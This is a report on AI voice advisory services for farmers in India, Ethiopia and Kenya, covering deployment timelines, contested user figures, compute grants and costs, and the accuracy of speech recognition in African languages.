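The nine-month project was MahaVISTAAR, which Maharashtra's government launched on 21 May 2025 (Pawar, *AI Farmer*, 2026). The state's agriculture department developed it with EkStep, the Centre for Open Societal Systems (COSS) and other partners, Elets eGov reported. A farmer asks a question by voice or text. The system translates it if necessary, searches material from research institutes and India's agriculture department, and gives a short answer for the farmer's village or district, with its sources. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) lists pests, market prices and weather among the usual subjects. EkStep says the AI model was the smaller part of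 the nine months' work, and much of the effort went into getting reliable data, handling Marathi dialects and catching dangerous errors, such as a wrong pesticide dose, before launch.

The number of people using MahaVISTAAR is hard to establish. Nandan Nilekani, EkStep's co-founder, told the summit on 20 February 2026 that 2.5 million farmers had downloaded the app. Maharashtra's chief minister gave the same number but called them users, according to Asianet Newsable. On 22 February, FinTech BizNews' *30 Lakh Farmers Accessed Maha-Vistaar AI App* (2026) reported that 3 million had accessed it. In March, EkStep wrote that over 3 million of the state's 16 million farmers were using it. By June, the state's agriculture minister claimed 4 million, according to the news agency IANS's *Maharashtra's Rs 36,585 Cr Loan Waiver & New Farm Tech* (2026). Eight days earlier, Pawar had reported only 1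 million downloads, which looks like an old figure. The World Bank's August article reported more than 3 million downloads.

Growth explains some of this. AppGoblin, a website that tracks mobile apps, estimated around March that the app had 2.8 million installations, including 537,000 from the previous four weeks. But it estimated that only about 220,000 people used the app in a month, or 8% of installations. These are outside estimates, and March falls before the main planting season, when farmers would have more questions. The monthly figure is still the only one of these figures meant to measure regular use, and it is less than a tenth of EkStep's.

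The Ethiopian government's Agricultural Transformation Institute (ATI) launched the country's version, Ethiopia OpenAgriNet, on 3 February 2026, according to ENA (2026), the state news agency. ATI wants to join up farm records now scattered across ministries and companies, connect them to the national digital identity system, and offer loans and market links as well as spoken advice. Adapting open software to a country costs money, even if the software is free to copy. Protean eGov Technologies, an Indian company, is building and supporting the platform under a contract worth 250 million rupees (a little under $3 million), according to ThePrint's *Protean secures work order of Rs. 25 Crore for Digital Public Infrastructure*.

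EkStep describes the platform as operational after three months, which is difficult to match with the public dates. Chola Securities' *Protean Egov Technologies Bags Rs 25-Cr Order For Ethiopia Agriculture Dpi Project* (2026) reported the order on 10 January, only 24 days before the launch. Work may have started well before the order became public, or the launch may have marked the start of the project more than the opening of a finished service, since the officials ENA quoted spoke of what the platform *will* deliver. EkStep gives no number of Ethiopian users.

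The three-week project belongs to Amul, the Indian dairy cooperative. Its assistant, Sarlaben, answers questions about cattle in Gujarati, through an app or an ordinary phone call. Amul's 3.6 million milk producers can use it, but that figure counts the cooperative's members rather than actual users. AI News (2026) reported that the app containing Sarlaben had about 1 million downloads.

### Why the later services were faster

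Going from nine months, or about 39 weeks, to three weeks is a cut of about 92%, which agrees with EkStep's claim of "over 90%". The same page also gives 97%, which is probably a mistake because it would mean launching in a little over a week.

It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from shared knowledge, because Amul had a large head start of its own. It had collected data for five decades, and every animal in its system has an identity number with records of its feed, illnesses and milk. EkStep's claim that later adopters were "better informed, not necessarily better resourced" is hard to accept for a cooperative with veterinary records on nearly 30 million cattle. Amul also began with one language and could make decisions as a single organisation, while Maharashtra had to coordinate thirty. Nilekani said that Amul acted at the prime minister's request, which probably also sped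 up the work.

Ethiopia's institute also already offered advice services, which reach 6.8 million users according to Addis Fortune, so it had experience of running such a service and a way to reach farmers.

The three projects also share organisations. COSS helped build MahaVISTAAR and then worked on the Ethiopian launch, according to Protean eGov Technologies' *Ethiopia OpenAgriNet* (2026). EkStep helped build MahaVISTAAR and then worked with Amul, which thanked EkStep's team for helping to develop its app, according to FoodTechBiz's *Amul launches 'Amul AI' to transform India’s cooperative dairy ecosystem*. People who have built something once are usually faster the second time, with or without a written playbook. These cases therefore can't show that newcomers would save as much time by using the documents, as the coalition's target requires.

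EkStep also chose the three examples, and it doesn't say whether other organisations tried to reuse the software and took longer. AI models and programming tools improved between the first project and the third, which would have helped any team that started later.

If Amul launched quickly because the Maharashtra team had already written the software and found the dangerous errors, then sharing worked as intended, and the reuse doesn't count against the method. But Amul also had cattle records, which no toolkit could have supplied. A Kenyan county without a reliable register of its farmers is closer to Maharashtra's position than to Amul's, and should plan for months of work even with a good toolkit.

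A fairer test would be for an organisation with no ties to EkStep or COSS to build a service from the published materials and record when it started and when the public could first use the service. This would measure only the time to launch. Finding out whether farmers grow or earn more requires trials.

### An example: spoken maize advice in western Kenya

Suppose a team wants to advise maize farmers in western Kenya by phone. The partners have not announced this use case, but it shows what the method would require.

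The team should begin by looking at what farmers can already use. FarmerChat, an AI assistant from the non-profit Digital Green, has over 1 million users in five countries, including Kenya, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future*. If FarmerChat already handles maize well, adding a missing language or a phone line to it would make more sense than building a rival. If the team can't explain what its own service would add, it should not build one.

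The team might choose as its persona a woman who grows an acre of maize near Bungoma, has a basic phone, and speaks Lubukusu at home and Swahili at the market. Choosing her rules out an app. It also guards against a problem AI News raised about Amul, where the first farmers to benefit may be those already comfortable with smartphones, who aren't necessarily those who most lack information. If everyone testing the Kenyan service owns a smartphone, the team has drifted from its persona.

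The purpose should be specific enough that the team can check whether the service achieves it. "Better farming advice" is too vague. A farmer whose field has fall armyworm, a caterpillar that eats young maize, has to decide within days whether to treat the field and with what. The team could aim for more callers to inspect their plants and treat them correctly within a week. If the team starts to report mainly on the number of calls answered, it has probably lost sight of this aim.

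The next step is to plan how the service will continue after the pilot. Kenya's county governments run farm extension, so the county agriculture department is the natural owner. The early meetings should include a county official who can approve spending, extension officers, crop scientists, a phone company and some farmers. It is a bad sign if the county only sends observers, or if a foreign grant covers the first year and the county hasn't budgeted for the second.

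The team can then work through Kapoor and Lall's enablers:

| What must be ready | A reasonable choice | A sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Use advice that Kenyan crop scientists have approved, and name the person who updates it | Callers hear last season's prices or the name of a withdrawn pesticide |
| Language | Start in Swahili, using existing models, and test with people who mix in Lubukusu | Older callers hang up early or ask a relative to speak for them |
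| Voice | Offer an ordinary phone call, and repeat the question back before answering | Callers ask the same thing several times |
| Workforce | Send difficult calls to extension officers and set aside paid hours for them | Officers keep answering farmers separately and ignore the system |
| Guardrails | Give a pesticide dose only when it comes from an approved source, and otherwise pass the call to an officer | Nobody knows who dealt with the last report of bad advice |

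The language row is harder than it looks because callers may not stick to one language. People+ai's *The Guardrails of Progress* (2026), written with Anthropic, begins with an imagined Maharashtra farmer who mixes Marathi with local Hindi dialects when he does business at the market. Farmers around Bungoma mix languages too, so a system that does well on recordings of carefully read Swahili could still fail on real calls.

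A pilot in a few villages should last at least one full planting season, because the team will learn very little from a service that opens after the armyworm has gone. Before the service opens, the team should agree on what would make them pause it. One confirmed case of a dangerous pesticide dose would be a sensible trigger.

The team should write the playbook as it goes, because people quickly forget their failed attempts once something works. The playbook would be ready to count towards the 100 when, for example, a district office across the border in Uganda could start from it without calling Bungoma every day. If the team also recorded the hours it spent on each task, it could replace the 30/70 rule with a measured figure for at least one service.

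## Finding computing power and paying for it

A spoken advice service needs computing power both to train its speech model and to answer callers. Training takes weeks or months of intensive computing and produces a file that the team can copy to any suitable machine. Running the model to answer callers, known as inference, takes much less power at any one moment, but the machines have to be ready every day for as long as the service lasts. A guest on a Carnegie Endowment podcast compared training to building an engine and inference to running a transport system, and thought many countries were making expensive mistakes by confusing the two.

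A single grant can pay for training, but inference needs a funder whose budget renews every year, such as the county agriculture department in the maize example.

### Training in Europe, running in Africa

The AI Hub for Sustainable Development describes its plan as "train on European supercompute today, deploy on African compute tomorrow". The plan starts in Europe mainly because Africa has few of the necessary machines. The continent has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to the World Economic Forum (2025). It has about 0.2% of the world's AI computing, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*.

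Processors are also expensive relative to incomes. Developers usually train AI models on graphics processors (GPUs). *Bridging the new digital divide*, by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, puts the cost of one GPU at 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya. Kenya's GDP per person is a little over $2,000, so this must be a fairly modest processor. The Nvidia A100s in Leonardo, Cineca's supercomputer in Bologna, each cost several times as much.

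Distance matters little for training, because a team in Nairobi can send its recordings to Bologna once and download the finished model. But a farmer on the phone would have to wait for each question to reach Italy and the answer to come back. GSMA notes that Africa depends on a handful of undersea cables, which adds delay and makes outages more likely. Leonardo would also be poorly suited to answering calls, even for nearby callers, because supercomputer centres typically grant time for a fixed period and make jobs wait in a queue.

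In August 2026, three companies announced an AI cloud in South Africa with more than 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 processors (Moyo, 2026, *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work*). But the World Economic Forum warns that new African data centres may sit empty. A start-up that needs computing power can't become a customer if it can't afford the hourly rate.

### The 1.5 million hours

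At the Nairobi AI Forum in February 2026, the AI Hub and Cineca announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 African innovators. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor. More than 500 people attended the forum, including officials, executives and investors, according to UNDP.

The start-ups can also use $3 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to the Embassy of Italy in Kenya's *From Turin, the AI Hub Ignites Africa-Europe AI Collaboration and Matchmaking* (2026). Cloud credits work like vouchers for renting computers.

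Both figures are totals for the whole AI Hub, whose start-ups also work on chest X-rays, crop disease and renewable energy. The partnership with India and Kenya accounts for only the part that goes to its own voice services, and the announcements don't give that part separately.

Most of the start-ups came through the AI Hub's Compute Accelerator Programme, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026. UNDP's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Application* (2025) offered 20 places to companies that had proved their market and needed computing power immediately, and 100 to younger ventures with "strong potential but limited readiness". UNDP promised both groups computing credits, technical mentoring and help finding staff and foreign partners. The programme selected 120 ventures, according to The Standard's *Kenya, Italy hand 130 African startups keys to AI revolution*, so the other ten apparently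 came by another route.

Shega's *AI Hub Compute Accelerator Programme Opens for African AI Innovators* lists the 14 priority countries that applicants had to come from. Uganda is not one of them, yet the Ugandan start-up Crane AI Labs trained its Luganda speech models on Leonardo. Crane may have entered through the AI Hub's separate programme for companies that build AI infrastructure. The partnership benefited from this flexibility, but another Ugandan start-up that read the rules would have concluded that it couldn't apply.

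### Hours announced and hours used

It is hard to tell how many of the 1.5 million hours have been used. At the forum, Italy's ambassador to Kenya, Vincenzo Del Monaco, described them as "distributed". In March, the AI Hub called them "mobilized" and reported that more than 50 start-ups were running live workloads, without separating those on Leonardo from those on commercial clouds. In June, UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global* (2026) reported that 130 start-ups "have accessed" Leonardo. The Embassy of Italy in Kenya describes the hours as "deployed". In August, *Bringing Africa's AI Innovators to Boulder*, from the American United Nations support group UNA Boulder, referred only to hours made available.

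The two counts of start-ups could both be right if many teams began work between March and June, or if opening an account counts as access. Neither count measures hours of use, so a company that ran one test on Leonardo for an afternoon counts the same as Crane. Supercomputer centres routinely log the jobs they run, so Cineca could probably settle the question by publishing a total.

The AI Hub's other totals also need careful reading. In March it reported that its start-ups were working in more than 40 African languages, but its target for 2028 was AI systems in more than 30. The target may refer to finished systems and the March figure to work in progress. The Hub also wants more than 200 innovators to have access to computing power by 2028, a fairly modest increase from 130.

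The AI Hub quotes the developers who have used Leonardo for voice models as saying, "Cloud credits let you experiment. CINECA lets you build." The advantage is probably uninterrupted access, since a long training run can need several processors for weeks. *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) had warned before the Hub opened that credits run out within months and that newer processors are rarely available.

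In June the AI Hub released a brief, *Compute Unlocked*, which profiles what the start-ups have built. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an account of how they grew with the help of computing time, cloud services and international contacts. In announcing the brief, UNDP mentions Chestify AI Labs, whose software has helped screen nearly 50,000 patients' chest X-rays, but doesn't say how much of that depended on Leonardo. Profiles can show other developers what a capable team did with its computing time, but they are weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because the publisher chooses whom to profile and the companies may want another grant.

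### What one share can train

If the AI Hub divided the hours equally, each of the 130 innovators would get about 11,500, enough to run eight processors for 60 days. The whole grant would run 57 processors continuously for three years. Leonardo has 13,824 A100 processors, according to State of AI's *Compute Index*, so the grant equals about four and a half days of the full machine.

An equal share is a useful amount for speech work. *Adaptation of Speech Recognition Models for Impaired Catalan Speech*, from the language research centre CLiC in Barcelona, reports a grant of 5,000 GPU-hours on the Spanish supercomputer MareNostrum 5. MareNostrum 5 has newer processors than Leonardo in Bologna, so the grant might equal around 10,000 hours on Leonardo, or most of one share. A Kenyan team adapting an existing speech model to another language could reasonably hope to manage with a similar amount.

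More ambitious voice projects need several shares. Translated, a translation company, received 200,000 hours on Leonardo, or about 17 equal shares, to develop voice technology for people with speech impairments, according to Translated's *Voice for Purpose Enters A New Phase with EuroHPC JU Support*. The National Library of Sweden received 50,000 hours for speech recognition, according to EuroHPC JU's *Training speech recognition models at the National Library of Sweden*. EuroHPC, the European body that allocates time on shared supercomputers, lists both allocations in "core hours", so the amount of GPU time is uncertain.

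No single share would be enough to train a large language model from scratch. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* records an award of 7 million hours on Leonardo for an Italian language model, which is about 600 equal shares and nearly five times the grant to all 130 African innovators. EuroHPC calls the unit "node hours" but probably means GPU-hours, since its *Abkarino*, which describes a chemistry model, gives the same figure of 610,000 in both units. Each Leonardo node contains four GPUs, so if Minerva's hours really are node hours, the gap is four times as large. Minerva is a national model, and the companies behind the strongest commercial models use far more computing power.

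A less ambitious language model can need much less computing power. EuroHPC awarded 40,000 node hours for a Slovene model, according to EuroHPC JU's *Slovene Sovereign AI*. That amounts to between 3 and 14 equal shares, depending on what a node hour means here. A few African start-ups could pool that much. They can also start with someone else's open model, as Crane did for its Swahili language model.

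Equal shares would probably waste computing time, because a young company that is still collecting recordings can't keep eight processors busy for two months. European companies at the AI Factory in Bologna can get 5,000 GPU-hours to try things out, or 10,000 to 50,000 for a larger project, according to Regione Emilia-Romagna, the regional government. If the AI Hub gave 100 early-stage ventures 5,000 hours each, it would have about 33,000 left for each of the other 30 innovators. Both amounts would be in line with the grants in Bologna.

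The total still looks small beside demand. The World Economic Forum estimates that African researchers and companies will lack 7 million GPU-hours for training over three years, and the grant would cover about a fifth of that. The true need could be well above this estimate, because people who have never had access to such machines may not plan projects that need them. The Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that just over 200 British applicants asked for more than 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Asking for hours is free, however, so African need could still be far below the British total.

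### Who runs the models afterwards

The AI Hub is relying on the Africa Compute Fund for the move to African machines. Despite its name, the Fund appears to be an infrastructure company. UNDP counts it among the Hub's innovators in Kenya, and it took part in the Turin event in March alongside other companies looking for European partners.

The company is building a hosting platform called Monarch. Developers such as Kenya's MsingiAI would place their models in Monarch's catalogue. A county or a bank would pay into an account in advance, and Monarch would deduct a small charge each time a caller's question used a model. The developer would earn something from each use.

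This arrangement suits farming because calls will probably bunch around planting time and pest outbreaks, and a county that pays per use doesn't have to rent idle processors for the rest of the year. Paying in advance also protects it from an unexpected bill. But the balance could run out during an armyworm outbreak, so the county would need a reserve or an agreement that the line stays open while it tops up the account.

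Monarch was still being developed in May 2026. The AI Hub reported that the platform's team was talking to MsingiAI, Crane and others about hosting their models, but gave no prices and named no paying customer. The GITEX Kenya demonstration that month included prepaid use and an offline wallet for financial services, so the partners have built at least some of the payment software.

Electricity is a harder problem than billing. The guest on the Carnegie Endowment podcast listed unreliable power, expensive connections and scarce capital among the main obstacles to building in Africa. In Bologna in June, Italian and African institutions agreed to work on modular data centres that can cope with variable power supplies. A small site can start with a few processors and grow with demand, so it is less likely to sit empty. But each site needs security, cooling and someone to make repairs, and these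 cost more per processor at a small site.

UNDP has a related plan for small computing nodes that run on renewable energy when it is available. According to UNDP's *Africa's AI Moment*, the agency spent $4.5 million between 2020 and 2024 on clean energy systems that now support this sort of work in Kenya and five other countries. UNDP wants the nodes to help start-ups and universities train and test models. A service that answers farmers' questions all day would need its own guaranteed capacity, or it would compete with students for the same processors.

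Phone companies might be better hosts. They already have buildings with backup power and ways to collect very small payments, and the calls already pass through their networks. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that UNDP signed a partnership with GSMA in October that gives priority to computing access.

### A hypothetical cost per farmer

Neither the AI Hub nor Kenya's government has published a running cost for a voice service. The calculation below is hypothetical. It imagines an advice line for Kenyan farmers that runs on rented processors, and all of its inputs are assumptions:

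- Each farmer makes 20 calls a year, and each call lasts three minutes.
- One processor can handle ten calls at once, and the busiest periods have five times the average number of calls.
- A processor costs $2 an hour to rent, and a phone minute costs two cents.
- One call in 20 goes to an extension officer, who spends ten minutes on it and costs $3 an hour.
- Engineers and crop specialists who maintain the service cost $100,000 a year.

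The processor price has some indirect support. Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?* cites a study of African data scientists in which only 4% paid for cloud processors. Most of those could afford about $1,000 a month, which bought roughly two hours a day on old equipment. That comes to about $17 an hour, which is too much for one old processor, so the price is probably for a server with eight of them, at around $2 an hour each.

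With 100,000 farmers, the line would carry 100,000 hours of calls a year. It would have 11 or 12 callers at a time on average and about 57 at the busiest times, so the service would need six processors. Renting them all year would cost about $105,000.

| Yearly cost per farmer (hypothetical) | 100,000 farmers | 10,000 farmers |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | $1.05 | $1.75 |
| Phone calls | $1.20 | $1.20 |
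| Extension officers | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Engineers and crop specialists | $1.00 | $10.00 |
| Total | $3.75 | $13.45 |

Processors account for less than a third of the larger service's cost and about an eighth of the smaller one's. Doubling the price of renting them would raise the larger service's cost per farmer from $3.75 to $4.80. Serving only a tenth as many farmers would raise it to $13.45, so a small pilot can look too expensive even if the full service would be affordable.

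The smaller service would also depend on a single processor, and a backup would add another $1.75 per farmer. Paying only for the processor time used could reduce the cost. On these assumptions, the farmers' calls need 20 cents' worth of computing each, plus whatever Monarch adds for its own costs and profit. Running the models on farmers' own phones would remove most of this bill, but would exclude anyone with a basic phone.

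### Money spent, committed and hoped for

At $3.75 per farmer, a service for 100,000 people would cost $375,000 a year. Fifteen services of that size, one for each of the partnership's first use cases, would cost about $5.6 million a year. Officials and companies have announced some far larger sums for African AI, but most of that money is for other purposes.

| Sum | Source of the money | Status | Link to the partnership |
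|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million GPU-hours | Cineca, through the AI Hub | Committed; an unknown part used | Trained some of its speech models |
| $3 million in cloud credits | Microsoft and Amazon | Committed; amount used unknown | Possible, but no share announced |
| €50 million | Harmonic Innovation Group's venture fund | Announced; unclear how much investors have committed | None shown |
| 10 billion shillings | Italy, according to Kenya's foreign ministry | Reported as committed | None shown |
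| Up to $10 billion | Backers of the AI 10 Billion Initiative | Hoped for | None shown |

In The Standard's *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*, the organisers of the Nairobi forum described the partnerships they wanted as market-based and outside official development assistance. The AI Hub's programme for infrastructure companies also takes a market-based approach. UNDP's *AI Infrastructure Builders Application* (2025) offers help with business plans and "facilitation of seed capital", meaning help finding investors. A bank might pay for voice services that bring it customers, but free advice for a farmer with one acre is harder to fund commercially and will probably need public money.

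The AI 10 Billion Initiative is the largest and least certain source of funding. UNDP and the AI Hub began designing it at the forum with the African Development Bank and private companies. They anticipate "phased commitments of up to" $10 billion for start-ups, data infrastructure and technical support, and hope to create up to 45 million jobs by 2035. That is about $222 per job, so the forecast must depend heavily on spending by others, or on jobs that appear as AI makes the wider economy more productive. In March the AI Hub still said the partners were designing the initiative together.

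Harmonic's €50 million is smaller and more definite. UNDP reported in February that the company had activated its venture platform with an "initial €50 million investment envelope". That could mean money already promised by investors or the fund's target size. A venture fund buys shares in companies it expects to grow. It might invest in the Africa Compute Fund, which signed an agreement with Harmonic at the forum, but it has little reason to cover running costs such as a Kenyan county's phone bill.

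Publicly funded programmes tend to be much smaller, but their budgets are easier to follow. *Africa Compute Initiative*, from Canada's development research agency, IDRC, lists total funding of 8.37 million Canadian dollars (about US$6 million) over 36 months to give African AI researchers more computing power.

The most puzzling sum is the 10 billion Kenyan shillings from Italy for 14 countries, which Capital FM reported in September. At the exchange rate that Njaaga used in October, this is about $77 million, or $5.5 million per country. Capital FM did not report whether Italy would provide grants, loans, equipment or investment, or over how many years.

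Judging by the number of countries, the money is probably for the AI Hub or another part of the Mattei Plan. The AI Hub began with 14 African partners, and the Compute Accelerator Programme was open to applicants from 14 countries. The money may come from an older commitment, since the Hub now has 18 partner countries. Someone may also have confused it with the AI 10 Billion Initiative, whose 10 billion is in dollars and isn't a purely Italian commitment.

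Nothing so far links the money to the trilateral partnership, though it might still help the partnership if it paid for computers in Africa that later ran the partners' voice services. Italy could clarify whether the two are linked by naming the programme, the budget that funds it and the 14 countries.

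## Building speech models for African languages

Speech recognition, the first step in a voice service, works much better in English than in most African languages. CraneAI Labs' *Crane Nemo ASR 1.2* reports, for example, that a speech model from Nvidia got roughly every word wrong in Luganda, Shona and Swahili until Crane retrained it. The retrained model gets 12% of words wrong in English, although English made up only about two of the 97 hours of speech used to retrain it.

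### Why English has a head start

Speech models for African languages are hard to build mainly because there is too little recorded speech. OpenAI trained Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model, on 680,000 hours of audio, much of it English. Kenya has over 60 languages, and *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 50 of them have no public digital resources. Swahili has the most, with over 20 datasets of text or speech.

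Dialects spread the recordings more thinly. Wanzare and colleagues divide Kikuyu into five dialects, and a model trained mostly on speakers from Kiambu may do worse with speakers from Nyeri.

Many African languages also express in one word what English expresses in several. The Swahili word *nitakupigia* means "I will call you". A language that builds words this way has a huge number of them, so each one appears less often in a model's training data. Getting one sound wrong also makes the whole word wrong, while in English the same error might affect only one of four words.

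Speakers often mix languages too. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) describes 61 hours of mixed speech in 16 African languages and varieties, collected from YouTube videos and podcasts. In the Swahili clips, which average about 21 seconds, speakers switched between Swahili and English about ten times per clip. The team chose clips because they contained mixing, so farmers calling an advice line may switch less often.

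### What an error rate measures

To score a system, developers compare its transcript with one that a person has made:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

A substitution is a wrong word, a deletion is a missing word and an insertion is an extra one. The rate can exceed 100% if the system adds enough words. Character error rate is the same calculation with letters and other characters in place of words:

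character error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / characters in the correct transcript

An extension officer might dictate this ten-word instruction for farmers: *Weka mbolea kilo hamsini kwa ekari moja kabla ya kupanda*, or "apply 50 kilos of fertiliser per acre before planting". If the software transcribes *hamsini* (50) as *themanini* (80), only one word in ten is wrong, a word error rate of 10%, but the fertiliser dose is 60% too high.

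If the software gets the number right but writes *kabla ya* ("before") as one word, that counts as a substitution and a deletion, so the word error rate is 20%, although no farmer would be misled. The character error rate is higher for the wrong number (about 7%) than for the joined words (about 2%), but 7% still looks like a good score for a dangerous instruction. A farm service should therefore count mistakes in numbers, crops and chemicals separately.

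Word spacing is a problem for speech recognition in Kenyan languages. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (Gatere, 2026) describes a Kikuyu system with a word error rate of 43%, but a character error rate of less than 8% when spaces are ignored. Some of the word errors are probably disagreements about where words begin and end.

### Collecting and transcribing speech

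For the AfriVoices-KE project, Wanzare and colleagues collected about 3,000 hours of speech in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali from 4,777 speakers, an average of about 38 minutes each. They paid the speakers, who recorded themselves on smartphones with an app that checked for background noise. Local mobilisers, often respected figures in the community, recruited most of the speakers.

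A quarter of the recordings are of people reading prepared sentences. In the rest, speakers answered a question or described a picture in their own words for up to 90 seconds. Read speech is cheaper because the transcript already exists, but people hesitate, use dialect and mix languages less when they read. Callers to a phone line ask questions in their own words, so free speech is probably worth the extra cost of transcription. The project also devoted 40% of its material to farming and food.

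A consent form alone was not enough. Many people were reluctant to give their identity and phone numbers, and some expected cash immediately after recording. The team found that it helped to work with trusted mobilisers, give clear explanations at the start and use WhatsApp groups for later questions. Speakers should also know who may use their recordings, which is a separate matter from who owns them.

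The app did not work reliably on older, cheaper phones. The project also recruited fewer people over 50 than it wanted and, in some areas, fewer women. A model trained on these recordings could score well on average and still do badly for an older woman with a basic phone.

Bad transcripts can make good recordings much less useful. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) examined 2,187 Kikuyu clips on which their system had a word error rate of at least 40%. They attributed 38.6% of these cases to noisy or unclear human transcripts. That share is rough, because they sorted the cases with an automatic rule that could classify any case with a very short transcript and a high error rate as a transcript problem. Teams can remedy bad transcripts fairly cheaply by agreeing on spelling and spacing before transcription starts and having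 a second speaker check the work.

### Choosing a model and training it

Developers usually build a speech model by taking a base model already trained on many languages and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings in the language they want. *The WAXAL ASR Benchmark* (2026) compares models with and without fine-tuning in 19 African languages. Small fine-tuned models had an average word error rate of 38.0%, against 64.9% for the best large model without fine-tuning.

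How much speech does fine-tuning need? Akera and colleagues trained Whisper on increasing amounts of Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% |
| 50 | 12.5% |
| 200 | 9.8% |
| about 1,400 | 7.1% |

The first 50 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings brought most of the improvement. But the same base model, trained on 270 hours of Kikuyu, had a median word error rate of 26.3%. The Kinyarwanda recordings were unusually clean, with one speaker at a time and little background noise, so 50 hours of recordings from farms and markets may not give the same result.

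The most useful comparison of base models for Kenya comes from Microsoft's research laboratory in Nairobi. Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, fine-tuned three models in Swahili and five other languages spoken in Kenya. Microsoft's *Paza*, a summary of the work, reports that accuracy levels off at 150 to 300 hours of speech. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the longest training runs used about 450 hours per language, and the team had fewer than 450 hours of recordings for four of the six languages. Those runs must have repeated some speech, and new recordings might have improved accuracy more than the repeated ones did.

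The base models differ in language coverage, accuracy and memory use. Meta's MMS covers 1,162 languages and gives each one an adapter, a small set of extra layers that developers can train separately. Starting from a related language's adapter, Samburu for Maasai and Sabaot for Kalenjin, cut character errors by 6–20% compared with starting from scratch. Microsoft's Phi-4 originally handled speech in only eight languages, none of them Kenyan. It was still the most accurate in four of the six languages, but needed nearly three times as much memory to train.

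Whisper did worst, with a character error rate of 71% in Kikuyu. Whisper sometimes repeats itself or adds words that nobody spoke, and Muchai and colleagues didn't remove this text before scoring. Akera and colleagues got much better results from a Whisper model in Kikuyu, so the base model probably isn't the only cause of the high error rate.

Recordings on the subject a model will be used for can help more than extra hours of general speech. When Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of Kikuyu farm speech to 200 general hours, Phi-4's character error rate on farm recordings fell by up to 83%. MMS improved on farm speech from the same collection, but its character error rate on farm speech from another source rose from 32% to 56%, which tests on the first collection alone would not have shown.

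The next choice is whether to use one model per language or one for several. In the Microsoft experiments, separate models were more accurate in 10 of 12 comparisons. A shared model is simpler to maintain and can improve accuracy for some languages, as it did for Somali with Whisper. Sunbird AI's *ASR Whisper 51 African Languages* is a single model for 51 languages. For a service in two or three languages, separate models seem the better default, provided callers can choose a language at the start. Both designs have trouble with callers who switch languages mid-sentence.

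Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle; good recordings are harder to get. Judging by the running times and processors that Muchai and colleagues list, one training run for one language took about 24 to 208 GPU-hours. An equal share of the AI Hub's time on Leonardo would be about 11,500 GPU-hours. A team needs many runs to get a model right, but this share would allow dozens with time left over.

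### What PazaBench and Paza show

Microsoft runs PazaBench, a public comparison of speech recognition models, and has its own models, called Paza, for six languages spoken in Kenya. In *PazaBench*, Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models in 39 African languages on almost 200,000 recordings. Microsoft Research's *PazaBench Leaderboard* has since grown to 61 languages.

The most accurate models came from Meta's Omnilingual family. The best had a median character error rate of 9% and a median word error rate of 34%, but it transcribed only 7.5 seconds of speech per second on one Nvidia A100. A smaller model from the same family transcribed 384 seconds of speech per second, with error rates of 14% and 48%. The hypothetical farm line in the previous section assumed that one processor could handle ten calls at once. The slower model could keep up with only about seven people talking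 at the same time, even before the processor did any work on the answers. Processing several clips together would raise that limit, but the faster model has much more spare capacity.

Two Paza models score poorly in the overall ranking, with median character error rates of 46% and 62%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Microsoft trained them for six languages and the ranking covers 39. The laboratory's training experiments better show what is possible in those six, although the released models may not match these scores exactly. The figures below are character error rates after the longest training runs. The laboratory trained MMS separately for each language and Phi-4 on all six together.

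| Language | MMS | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kikuyu | 17% | 33% |
| Dholuo | 18% | 17% |
| Swahili | 25% | 26% |
| Kalenjin | 30% | 26% |
| Somali | 36% | 24% |
| Maasai | 36% | 48% |

Maasai has the highest error rate with Phi-4 and ties for the highest with MMS, as one might expect given how few recordings it has. Surprisingly, Swahili doesn't have the lowest. The Swahili recordings came from a different collection, so the table is more useful for comparing the two models than for comparing the difficulty of the languages. Phi-4's error rate on Kikuyu also fell to 21% when the team trained it on Kikuyu alone.

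Another weakness of PazaBench, which its developers acknowledge, is that some models may have been trained on the public test recordings, which would inflate their scores. In a 2026 competition for six East African languages, the material supplied to competitors contained leaked test transcripts. *AfriVoices Edge ASR*, which won with an average word error rate of 34.8%, discloses the leak, and its developer found and removed the transcripts. PazaBench also doesn't yet test models on speech with background noise or mixed languages, both of which will be common in calls.

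### Testing with farmers, then repeating

Microsoft let farmers try early Kikuyu and Swahili models on phones. According to Microsoft Research's *Paza*, the farmers pointed out where transcripts failed and which errors bothered them most, and the team used this feedback to train the next versions. Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, helped with the fieldwork. Microsoft hasn't published how many farmers took part or how much their comments improved accuracy, so the tests are a good example of the method but can't show how well it worked.

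A team building a maize advice line could do the same with a few dozen farmers, who should use their own phones, at home or in the field, and ask about problems they actually have. With the farmers' permission, the team can then transcribe the questions the service got wrong, add some to the training set and keep others for the next test. It must not use the same recordings for both, because the test scores would then rise even if the service had not improved.

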